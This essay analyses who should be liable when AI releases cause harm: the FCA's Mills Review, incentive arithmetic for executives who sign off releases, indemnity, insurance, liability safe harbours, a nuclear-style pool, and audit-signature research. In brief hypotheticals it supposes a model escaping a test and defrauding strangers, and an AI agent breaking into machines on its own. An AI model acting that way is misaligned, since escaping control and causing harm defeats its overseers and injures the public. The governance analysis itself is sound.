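The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail finance. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), came out on 6 July and centres on a spectrum of autonomy. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) explains that people perform and direct individual tasks at one end of the spectrum, and set boundaries, grant permissions and watch the results at the other.

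Mills concluded that the Senior Managers Regime still works when AI supports human decisions. This covers AI in what the review calls "Operator, Collaborator and Consultant modes", according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). But Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports that more autonomous and opaque systems may make it harder to identify who was responsible and to maintain meaningful human control.

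Loan approvals illustrate the difficulty. If employees approve each loan, their manager can show that she trained them, sampled their decisions and dealt with complaints. If an AI agent approves thousands of loans a day, she mostly makes her own decisions beforehand, when she approves the limits and tests, and afterwards, when she watches for problems and decides whether to stop the agent. Mills wants firms to rely on continuous monitoring instead of a single check before launch. But A&O Shearman note that a model can become less reliable over time and give different answers to similar questions, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened and why. A manager may have taken sensible steps and still be unable to prove that they had any effect.

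None of the firms that Mills consulted wanted to change the accountability model, though many wanted clearer guidance. This is weaker support for the model than it sounds, because firms may be more comfortable with a familiar rule that leaves some room for interpretation than with a new one. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the complaint that holding managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand is unduly burdensome. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect senior managers to understand the AI. The complaint has some force if understanding means being able to explain every output, which even a model's developer can't do, but much less if it means knowing what the system is allowed to do, how it has failed in tests and who can switch it off.

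Mills also supported personal accountability, arguing that firms in a technological arms race might treat regulatory sanctions as "a priced risk rather than a constraint", but that a personally accountable manager has a reason to resist. He recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can show that they took reasonable steps as AI becomes more autonomous, and how accountability works when several systems are connected.

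The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed on 19 October. It gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, discussions with industry and schemes for testing AI. It focuses on three areas, including governance and accountability, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), and aims to help firms apply the existing rules to AI. The FCA has long said it won't write special rules for AI.

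Examples can show a manager what a good firm does, but they are less useful for finding the minimum required, because a firm can fall short of good practice without breaking a rule. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports that Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the paper does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. The reminder confirms who is accountable but doesn't specify how much those managers must do.

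The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the regime prescribes no senior manager responsibility for AI, so firms have to decide for themselves which manager holds it. The accountants Grant Thornton, in *Mills Review*, expect that most senior managers, if not all, will have some AI oversight duties and will need to include them in their statements of responsibilities. That is sensible if each duty is specific. But if eight statements at one bank all include "oversight of AI", they recreate the problem of many hands that they were supposed to prevent.

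The rest of the regime is changing too. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a bill, before the House of Lords in July, that would remove the more prescriptive requirements from statute. The FCA has also proposed letting firms fill some senior roles by notifying it instead of seeking its approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry that unsuitable people could get through. If regulators check managers less beforehand, they will depend more on proving fault afterwards, which autonomous AI makes harder.

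### Punishing executives when harm occurs

The argument for going further is that executives can make a fortune from a risky release and lose little if it goes wrong. Tsetis (2026) makes this case from experience in *Giorgos Tsetis*, a commentary for Fortune. Tsetis co-founded a hair-growth supplement company and now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Tsetis argues that fines are often small compared with a company's value, so they become another business expense. Personal liability made Tsetis worry about dangers missing from the safety checklist, insist on hearing about problems early and accept delays that cost money.

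Tsetis makes one of the strongest recent calls for personal liability, but accepts that nobody can guarantee an AI system is safe and doesn't want to punish every failure. The proposal targets leaders who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, severely underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings or hide problems. A court could identify this dishonesty, recklessness and neglect without asking whether the system later caused harm.

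American food and drug law comes closer to punishing an executive for the outcome. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a national supermarket chain after inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses. He had delegated sanitation to others. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, not that he intended it. His fine was $250. Even under this rule, an executive who was powerless to prevent the violation is not guilty.

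Britain has a much harsher law for bankers, with more demanding conditions. Since 2016, senior bank managers have faced up to seven years in prison for a decision that causes their bank to fail. The prosecution must also prove that the manager knew of the risk and that her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected.

A pure outcome standard would drop those conditions. Its main attraction is simplicity, since a court would not need to decide which tests a careful signer would have ordered. But the signer controls only some of the causes of harm. For the looser filter to wreck thousands of machines, a criminal had to ask for a worm, the model had to write one that worked, and the victims had to be running vulnerable software. Another executive could approve the same filter on the same evidence, be lucky, and keep a bonus. An outcome standard would ruin only the unlucky executive,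 although both made the same decision.

The reply is convincing about blame but doesn't settle the question of incentives, because a rule that is unfair to the unlucky can still make everyone more careful. Whether they take the right amount of care depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

### What the signer gains and loses

Suppose a release is worth B to society and has a chance p of causing harm H. Society should approve it if the benefit is larger than the expected harm, or p is below B/H. The signer gains g from approving, perhaps through a bonus or a promotion. If harm occurs, there is a chance s that she is punished and loses L. If she cares only about her own interests, she instead approves when p is below g/(sL).

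A major release at the fictional developer has a benefit of $100 million and a possible harm of $20 billion, so society's limit is a 0.5% chance of harm. If s is one half and L is $5 million, each percentage point of risk costs the signer $25,000 on average. She then approves the release at any risk below 2%, four times society's limit, if her private gain is $50,000, but only below 0.2%, well under the limit, if her gain is $5,000.

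| Chance of harm | Net value to society | Signer who gains $50,000 | Signer who gains $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$80 million | +$47,500: approves | +$2,500: approves |
| 0.3% | +$40 million | +$42,500: approves | −$2,500: refuses |
| 1% | −$100 million | +$25,000: approves | −$20,000: refuses |
| 3% | −$500 million | −$25,000: refuses | −$70,000: refuses |

At a 1% risk, the signer with the larger bonus approves a release that costs society $100 million on average. At a 0.3% risk, the signer with the smaller bonus blocks a release that is worth $40 million. Both face the same threatened punishment, so it makes little sense to ask whether $5 million is too much or too little without knowing how the company pays the signer. To match society's limit in this example, the loss would have to be 400 times the private gain, or $20 million for the signer with the larger bonus and $2 million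 for the other. Ending launch bonuses would probably be easier than finding the right punishment for each one.

The private gain g also includes any loss she avoids by approving. If refusing carries a 10% chance of losing a job worth $1 million to her, that adds $100,000 to g. The signer with the $5,000 bonus would then approve risks of up to 4.2%, so protection from dismissal can matter more than the size of the bonus.

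The chance of punishment, s, is just as important. Harm may appear years later, after the signer has left, or investigators may never trace it to her decision. If s falls to 10%, the signer with the $50,000 bonus accepts risks of up to 10%. A company's promise to cover her costs, called an indemnity, has a similar effect because it reduces L.

These limits apply to each release, so the risk accumulates over several releases. If the risks are independent, six releases a year at society's limit of 0.5% would give about a 3% chance of at least one disaster. At the 2% that the better-paid signer accepts, the chance would be about 11%.

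The calculation is simplified. Nobody can measure the chance of a rare disaster precisely enough to tell 0.2% from 0.5%. Most people also fear a $5 million loss more than the expected loss suggests, which would make real signers more cautious, and many would refuse a dangerous release out of conscience. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually respond. Still, the calculation shows how the same law could make one signer reckless and another timid.

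### Negligence and signers who cannot pay

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that either rule can lead people to take the right amount of care if they can pay for all the harm they cause. Under strict liability, they must pay for that harm however careful they were, so they take every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Under negligence, they take the care the law requires because doing so frees them from liability.

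A signer can't pay for $20 billion of harm, so strict liability gives her too little reason to take care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that negligence gives people who can't pay in full a stronger reason to take care, though it can still be too weak if their assets are small enough relative to the harm.

Suppose further tests and fixes would reduce the risk of a release from 1% to 0.4%. They would also delay the launch and cost the signer $20,000 of her $50,000 bonus. For society, the reduction in risk is worth $120 million, before the cost of the delay. With the same s and L as before, her expected gain is:

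| Rule | Skips the tests | Orders the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Negligence | $25,000 | $30,000 |

Under strict liability, the tests reduce her expected punishment from $25,000 to $10,000. That saves her $15,000, which is less than the $20,000 they cost, so she skips them. Under negligence, she faces no punishment if she runs the tests, because she has done what the law requires. That saves her the full $25,000, so she orders them.

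In this example, a negligence rule gets her to run the tests if she could lose more than $4 million, while under strict liability the threshold is about $6.7 million. Below $4 million, she skips the tests under both rules. Prison or a professional ban can make her possible loss larger than her wealth, which is one economic argument for such punishments. They also have drawbacks, including that good candidates may turn the job down.

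A negligence standard also removes much of the excess caution. The signer with the $5,000 bonus refused a release with a 0.3% risk because she might be punished for a reasonable decision. She can approve it if she knows what a court will require and that she would be cleared. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that an unclear standard can lead people to take too much care or too little, depending on how uncertain it is and how likely they are to face punishment. The missing guidance on reasonable steps could therefore distort signers' decisions. One way to provide more certainty is a safe harbour, which protects people who meet stated conditions.

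Shavell identified another weakness of negligence. A careful person pays nothing for the harm that remains, so she has no reason to ask whether the activity is worth doing. After the tests, the release still carries an expected harm of $80 million. If its benefit were only $50 million, society would be better off without it, but a signer who had followed every step could approve it without risking liability. Courts have more experience judging how carefully someone did something than whether she should have done it so often. A company that had to pay for harm even when it was careful would have to weigh that harm against the benefit, at least up to the limit of its own wealth.

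In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that safety regulation works better than liability when those who cause harm can't pay for it or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Both are likely to be true of a signer. A regulator that can act before any harm occurs also needs much smaller punishments. If it inspected one release in five and fined the signer $150,000 for skipping the tests, her expected loss would be $30,000, enough to make her order them. Under negligence alone, that would take a threat of more than $4 million.

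## Ways to limit personal liability, and who bears the loss instead

A signer can't pay for a disaster, and companies and legislatures have long protected people in her position from personal liability. Each kind of protection moves the loss to someone else, whether the company, its shareholders, an insurer, taxpayers or the victims.

Whether the protection covers the signer or the company matters a great deal. If the executive at the fictional developer has immunity and the developer does not, the owners of the wrecked machines can still sue the developer, which has money to pay damages. If a law shields only the developer, the executive may be the only person they can sue.

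### Indemnity and insurance

Anthropic and OpenAI, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations. Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* lets a company indemnify anyone who faces a lawsuit or investigation because of their role there, including a safety officer well below the board. If the owners of the machines sue her, the company can pay her lawyers and any settlement, fine or damages.

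Shareholders can also sue an executive on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. Any damages go to the company, so it would be paying itself if it covered a judgment against her. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains that the company has no power to do so.

To qualify for an indemnity, the executive must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that she was acting in the company's interests, or at least not against them. This condition protects the company better than the public. An executive who ignored a warning about worms to keep a launch date may have sincerely believed that launching on time was good for the company. Denying indemnity for recklessness towards outsiders therefore requires a separate rule.

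An indemnity also depends on the company being willing and able to pay. Delaware law requires a company to reimburse an officer's legal costs if she wins, but otherwise mostly leaves the decision to the company. A signer should therefore get a written promise of indemnity before her first release, because a company in the middle of a scandal may prefer to blame her. Even a written promise is worth little if a disaster bankrupts the company.

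Directors' and officers' insurance fills some of these gaps. The company pays the premium, and the insurer pays the individual directly when the company can't or won't. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. The victims' families had to bring their own claims against the company.

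These policies usually exclude deliberate fraud once a court has established it in a final ruling. They also tend to exclude claims for injury and property damage, which companies insure separately. The executive's policy might therefore cover a shareholder suit over the worm but not a suit by the owners of the machines. For that suit, she would depend on the indemnity or on the company's general liability policy.

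These protections work well together for outside directors of American public companies. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found only 13 cases in 25 years in which these directors paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets. A signer is probably more exposed, because outside directors don't run the company day to day.

An insurer could in principle replace some of the lost pressure by inspecting a company's safety work and charging careless companies more. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers of directors and officers did very little of this. Britain's FCA forbids a firm to pay a manager's fine or to insure her against it, although the firm can still pay for her defence.

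### How insurers treat AI

Most policies for directors and officers have no terms on AI, which leaves the insurer and the policyholder to argue about cover after a claim. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including these. It removes cover for claims arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI. An AI developer would lose nearly all of its protection, because almost any claim against its executives would involve AI, while an ordinary manufacturer might lose only part.

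So far, the AI-related legal claims that worry these insurers are mostly about what executives told investors. Cornerstone Research, which tracks American securities class actions, counted 15 related to AI in 2024, up from 7 the year before. Many of these suits accused companies of exaggerating what their AI could do. A signer who publicly vouches for a model's safety could face a similar suit if the company's share price falls after an accident.

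Developers also have trouble insuring themselves. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was lower. Even $300 million is 1.5% of the $20 billion harm in the earlier example. Above the insured amount, an indemnity from a developer depends on whether the developer has the money to pay it.

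### The business judgment rule and exculpation

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors made a business decision on an informed basis, in good faith and for the company's benefit. The rule stops judges from second-guessing a decision merely because it lost money, but it does not protect directors who failed to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk from the chief executive and without reading the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent.

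The ruling alarmed directors at a time when insurance was already hard to get. The following year, Delaware allowed companies to adopt exculpation clauses, which free directors from paying damages for breaching their duty of care. It extended the option to senior officers in August 2022. The clause has to be in the company's charter, as JD Supra's *Amendment to Delaware Law Allows Corporations to Extend Liability Protections* explains, and can't cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional wrongdoing or an improper personal benefit.

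A clause limiting personal liability protects officers less than directors. According to the National Law Review, an officer remains liable in claims by the company or on its behalf, and a court can still order her to stop what she is doing. The clause mainly helps her when shareholders sue for their own losses, which they must then bear themselves. The law firm Mintz (2022) adds that her conduct is still a breach, so a lawyer or accountant who helped her commit it can still be liable.

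A safety officer may not qualify for this protection. The law covers posts such as chief executive, chief financial officer and chief legal officer, and the highest-paid executives named in a public company's filings. Others qualify only if they agree in writing that Delaware courts may treat them as officers. A company that wants to cover its signer must get this agreement before she makes the decision.

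The business judgment rule and exculpation give an executive limited protection when her company releases an AI system. Both concern what she owes to the company and its shareholders, so neither stops a regulator from fining her or the owners of the wrecked machines from suing her.

### Immunity and caps for individuals

A statute can also protect an assessor against claims by outsiders. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, someone injured by a federal employee's negligence on the job can't sue the employee personally. The United States becomes the defendant instead. The victim can still claim from the government, which is able to pay, unless one of the government's own immunities applies, such as the one for policy decisions.

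The PREP Act of 2005 protects companies and individuals from liability when they make, distribute or administer vaccines and drugs in a declared health emergency, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Injured people can apply to a government fund instead. By 2025 the fund had received more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 measures and paid a few dozen, and a fund that pays so rarely is a poor replacement for a lawsuit.

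A damage cap limits how much someone owes without removing liability. In Virginia, an officer sued by shareholders or the company generally owes no more than the greater of $100,000 or her last 12 months' cash pay. The cap does not apply if she knowingly broke the criminal law or committed wilful misconduct. A legislature could similarly cap what someone who signs an AI safety assessment owes to outsiders, and make the company pay the rest.

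Either approach answers much of the complaint that limits on personal liability abolish responsibility. The signer would still have to explain her decision, and the company would still owe the victims whatever it owed before. The complaint is stronger when the law protects the company from liability.

### Ball's safe harbour for certified developers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes limiting the tort liability of developers that volunteer for private oversight. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. A developer that earned a certificate could not face tort claims for harm other people caused by misusing its models.

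The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. It would still be liable for its own use of a model, for example if one escaped from a test and defrauded strangers. Statutes such as consumer protection laws would still apply.

A developer with a certificate is no longer liable for ordinary negligence. Suppose it carelessly fails to test whether the looser filter lets the model write computer worms, and one of those worms wrecks people's machines. The owners would have to bear their own losses unless a court considered the failure gross negligence. They could still sue if the executive had signed despite a clear warning.

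Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners don't pay when a customer uses it for fraud. Because intelligence is involved in everything people do, a court could treat almost any crime as a foreseeable use of a model. Claimants would also tend to sue the richest company involved, and juries without expertise would set the first safety standards.

The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility, and telephone companies have no comparable role in screening what their customers say. The private bodies could require such monitoring in advance, which might prevent more harm than lawsuits would, but the requirement would not help victims when the monitoring fails.

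Ball also points out that only about half the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. That is a good argument for a compensation fund. The proposal doesn't include one, so victims of misuse who lost their claim would get nothing from the developer.

The commission could revoke a private body's licence, and all the developers that body had certified would lose their protection. This is meant to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, but a careful company could lose its safe harbour because of another company's accident. Ball would also accept softer versions of the scheme. One would protect developers when the damage was below a threshold such as $500 million. Above it, the law might presume that they had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, or it might offer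 no protection.

### The Illinois bill

The Illinois bill did nearly the opposite, protecting developers only when the harm was enormous. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, in February. It covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

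A developer would not have been liable for such harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, it had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model's risks. It could also meet these conditions by agreeing to follow the EU's Code of Practice or by entering into certain testing agreements with a federal agency. It could skip the documents if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially in abilities or risks from one it had already evaluated. That exception would probably have covered most of the fictional developer's 300 smaller changes.

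Under the bill's thresholds, a developer whose carelessness helped someone kill 99 people with a chemical weapon could have owed damages to every family, as long as nobody else was seriously hurt, but would have owed nothing if the weapon had killed 100. The bill might not have covered the case of the looser filter, since a criminal asked for the worm and released it, but it would have covered an AI agent that broke into the same machines on its own.

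OpenAI backed the bill, which its sponsor called "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that fault typically doesn't matter when a company does something highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with lawmakers in other states on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

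The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, also opposed the bill. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The poll probably shows that the idea was unpopular, but a question about exempting companies leaves out what the companies would have to do in return.

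In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that the company had testified for the bill because it would help align state rules with national standards, and that it had said nothing about the safe harbour. Her account plays down OpenAI's earlier support, since the safe harbour was the bill's main benefit to developers.

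Illinois bill SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate extended its deadline three times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which requires annual outside audits of the largest developers' safety frameworks. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

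Neither SB 3444 nor Ball's proposal clearly protects the signer. The Illinois bill defined a developer as a "person or organization" that had trained a frontier model, and an executive who approves a release may not fit that definition. Employees are generally liable for their own negligence, so if the employer is immune, the victims' lawyer has a strong reason to sue the employee instead. Any law that shields a company should therefore state whether it also shields the company's employees.

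### Strict liability for the company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from July, takes nearly the opposite approach. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wants states to make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The thresholds of 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage resemble those in Illinois, but significant disruption of critical infrastructure would also count. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own.

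If several developers contributed to a model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them, and that developer could then seek contributions from the others. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. Businesses that only use or resell a model would be exempt from the bill, but not from other laws.

The Future of Life Institute's best argument for strict liability is that victims can't easily prove negligence when a few companies hold the records of design, training and safety decisions (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to reconstruct what the executive knew when she approved the filter.

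The bill's wording may extend liability beyond the group named in its summary, "the small number of companies" that train or control these models. It defines a developer to include any person who controls a developer through "day-to-day managerial authority" over matters such as evaluation or release. Board members are exempt only if they don't exercise that authority, which implies the definition can include individuals. An executive who approves releases could therefore be strictly liable for an entire catastrophe, with no cap. A sentence excluding employees would fix this without reducing the company's liability.

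Another clause could leave the company without insurance. To stop developers from pushing liability onto their customers, the bill voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify or defend one. The institute presumably didn't intend to ban insurance, but an insurance policy is such a contract, and a court might read the clause literally. If one did, victims would depend entirely on the developer's own assets, since the bill creates no fund and doesn't require developers to hold reserves.

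### Nuclear power's pooled fund

The nuclear industry arranges funding for accidents before they happen. In the 1950s, companies were reluctant to build American reactors because insurers would cover only a small part of the losses from a possible catastrophe. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which has since changed a good deal.

The operator of a large American reactor now buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all such reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments of at most about $25 million. With more than 90 reactors, this brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation.

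Nuclear accident insurance covers anyone who might be liable, including the reactor's designer and the plant's staff. Lawyers call this channelling, because the operator's insurance and the industry's shared pool pay the claims regardless of who made the mistake. In the most serious accidents, the operator also has to give up its usual defences, so victims don't need to prove negligence. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million and the other operators contributed nothing.

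Imagine that an AI agent causes $20 billion of damage after a criminal misuses it, and that its developer met all the conditions for protection under each scheme. The scheme determines who would pay:

| Scheme | Developer was careful | Developer was negligent | Developer was reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | Victims | Developer | Developer |
| Ball's safe harbour | Victims | Victims, unless the negligence was gross | Developer |
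| Illinois SB 3444 | Victims | Victims | Developer |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Pool like the nuclear one | Pool, up to its cap | Pool, up to its cap | Pool, up to its cap |

A developer can pay for losses only until its money runs out. A pool would help. If five developers each promised to pay $4 billion after an accident at any one of them, together they could cover a $20 billion loss. Each would also have a reason to care about the others' safety work. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, though they also had regulatory and political reasons to do so.

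The comparison is imperfect because a reactor has one operator, a federal licence and a fixed location, whereas several companies may have modified an AI model before it did any harm. There are also only five developers, compared with 90 reactors, and one newly discovered way to defeat safeguards could affect all their models at once. The cap effectively subsidises the industry by leaving the largest losses with victims or taxpayers. Still, a pool is the only one of these schemes that both protects the signer from damages and provides a source of money for victims.

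### Whether people with protection take less care

The main objection to all these arrangements is that people are less careful with other people's money. In the earlier calculation, the signer with a $50,000 bonus and $5 million to lose approved risks of up to 2%. If an indemnity covered 90% of her loss, she would approve risks of up to 20%. A company that remains liable has its own reasons to stop her, but weaker ones if its leaders wanted the release as much as she did.

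Most protections from personal liability exclude recklessness and dishonesty. False statements are easier to detect than recklessness, because an investigator can compare the file with the test logs. Proving recklessness requires showing that the signer knew about the risk, so the exclusion can give her a reason not to find out. If she never orders a test for worms, for example, nobody can show that she ignored its result. Someone therefore still has to be liable for ordinary negligence, and the company is a better choice than the signer because it can pay more and decide which tests to require.

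Clawback takes back pay that an executive has already received. Since 2023, companies listed on the main American stock exchanges have had to recover excess bonuses from executives after correcting serious accounting errors, even if the executives weren't at fault. The companies may not indemnify them for the loss. If a similar rule made AI developers reclaim bonuses whenever they corrected a safety report, their executives would have a reason to leave errors uncorrected. It would be safer to require repayment when the signer is found to have hidden or ignored evidence.

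The amount the company can claw back also matters. If it can take back only the $50,000 launch bonus, a signer who loses the bonus is no worse off than if she had refused to sign, so she has no financial reason to refuse. Clawback can deter her only if it also covers pay she would otherwise have kept, such as shares from earlier years. Many AI executives own enough shares for losing them to hurt, but a successful launch can also make those shares more valuable.

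These sanctions can be large. After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board took back or cancelled about $69 million of pay from its former chief executive, John Stumpf. In 2020 a federal regulator also banned him from banking for life and fined him $17.5 million. Federal rules prohibited the bank from reimbursing him for the fine.

A company could soften even a ban with a generous severance payment. A ban also needs an authority that can impose it. Regulators can bar bankers and nuclear workers from their industries, but AI safety officers in the United States have no such regulator.

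In the US nuclear industry, the Price-Anderson Act protects individual workers from having to pay for a meltdown, but regulators can still bar them from the industry. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid. Three years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission barred one of the plant's engineers from the industry for five years over false statements about earlier inspections, and a jury later convicted him. His defenders called him a scapegoat for managers who had wanted to keep the reactor running.

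## Evidence on how personal exposure changes decisions

The earlier calculations assumed that a signer weighs her own gains and losses before she approves a release. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption on auditors, forecasters, public managers, doctors and chief executives, but no published study appears to cover people who sign off AI releases. The methods that work for auditors would be hard to apply to this group because they need thousands of comparable signatures, and only a handful of people do this job at an AI developer.

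### Signing a report or appearing on a form

An audit partner leads the team that checks a company's accounts and, like an AI signer, must decide whether to vouch for other people's work. In Britain, audit partners have had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies' accounts from the year before the signature requirement with those from the year after. They also matched those companies with others in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so they looked for signs of it in the accounts. One sign is discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting judgments and that a statistical model of the business can't explain. Large discretionary accruals suggest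 that managers are manipulating the figures. In a comparison with 2,104 observations, this measure fell by 0.041 more at the British companies than at the others. Audit fees also rose.

The main weakness is that the rule came in the middle of a financial crisis, and a comparison with foreign companies removes only the effects that the crisis had everywhere.

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, suggested a similar signature rule in 2009. Audit firms objected that partners would face more lawsuits and would order unnecessary work to protect themselves. In 2015 the board decided instead to require firms to name the partner on a separate form. The firm files this form within 35 days after the audit report first appears in a company's official filings, and only the firm signs the report.

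Li, who had worked on the British study, also co-wrote *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019), which studied the first months of the American rule, from 31 January to 29 June 2017. Its sample had 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. A simple comparison with the previous year gave mixed results. Discretionary accruals fell, but auditors seemed to give more wrong opinions on companies' internal controls.

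The researchers then compared the affected companies with two groups that the rule should not have affected. Some had already named their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting, and others had received their audit report just before the rule took effect. Compared with these groups, the affected companies showed no significant change on eight of nine measures of quality, but they did recognise bad news in their profits sooner. Their audit fees rose by about 4% compared with companies that had already named their partner, but not compared with those that had received their report just before the rule.

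These control groups are important. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the same first year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 2018 version of that work compared companies only with their own past, so it could not separate the rule's effects from those of other changes at the time.

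The change in discretionary accruals wasn't statistically significant in the comparison with early disclosers, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. A small effect is still possible, but one even half as large as the British effect is unlikely.

The difference has two plausible explanations. Signing a report may make a partner feel responsible in a way that appearing on a form weeks later does not. American partners also already faced inspections, sanctions and a more litigious legal system, so a published name may have added little. Evidence from the Netherlands is a reason not to rely too much on the first explanation. In *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues found no substantial change in quality after the Netherlands required partners to sign, using Britain, which had not yet adopted its own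 rule, as the comparison.

Investors don't seem to have found the American forms very useful either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) reports that early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms came out.

The American study is probably the best guide to what a public list of AI signers would achieve on its own, and it suggests the effect would be small. Naming could matter more at an AI developer, because nobody inspects its signers the way American regulators inspect auditors. But it could also matter less, because investors can compare an audit partner's work across many companies and years, while an AI signer has only a few major releases to be judged on. A developer that is going to name its signer anyway might as well have her sign the safety case itself, which takes almost no extra effort. Britain, where partners sign the audit report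 itself, is the only place where researchers found a clear improvement.

### Judging the reasoning or the result

Psychologists have run experiments on a distinction close to the one between process and outcome standards. People under process accountability expect to explain how they reached a judgment, while people under outcome accountability expect someone to check only whether they were right. The stakes are usually a score or an awkward conversation, so the experiments are better evidence about answerability than about liability.

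Early results favoured holding people accountable for their process rather than for outcomes. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked people to judge other people's attitudes, and found that those who had to explain their procedure judged better than those who answered only for outcomes. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, since it adds pressure without advice on how to succeed.

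Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to know, before they make up their minds, that they will need to explain themselves, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask. People who know the audience's opinion tend to adopt it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments that they were right.

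A signer at an AI company often works under conditions that discourage honest judgment, because she knows that the chief executive wants to launch and she may have to write her reasons after everyone has agreed on the date. On this evidence, a board that wants her honest view should ask for it early, without revealing its own preference.

Most of these experiments lasted a single session and used questions to which the experimenters already knew the answers. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, including Tetlock, ran a ten-month experiment, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017). In it, 1,850 volunteers forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. There were 137 questions, and forecasters could update their answers until each question closed.

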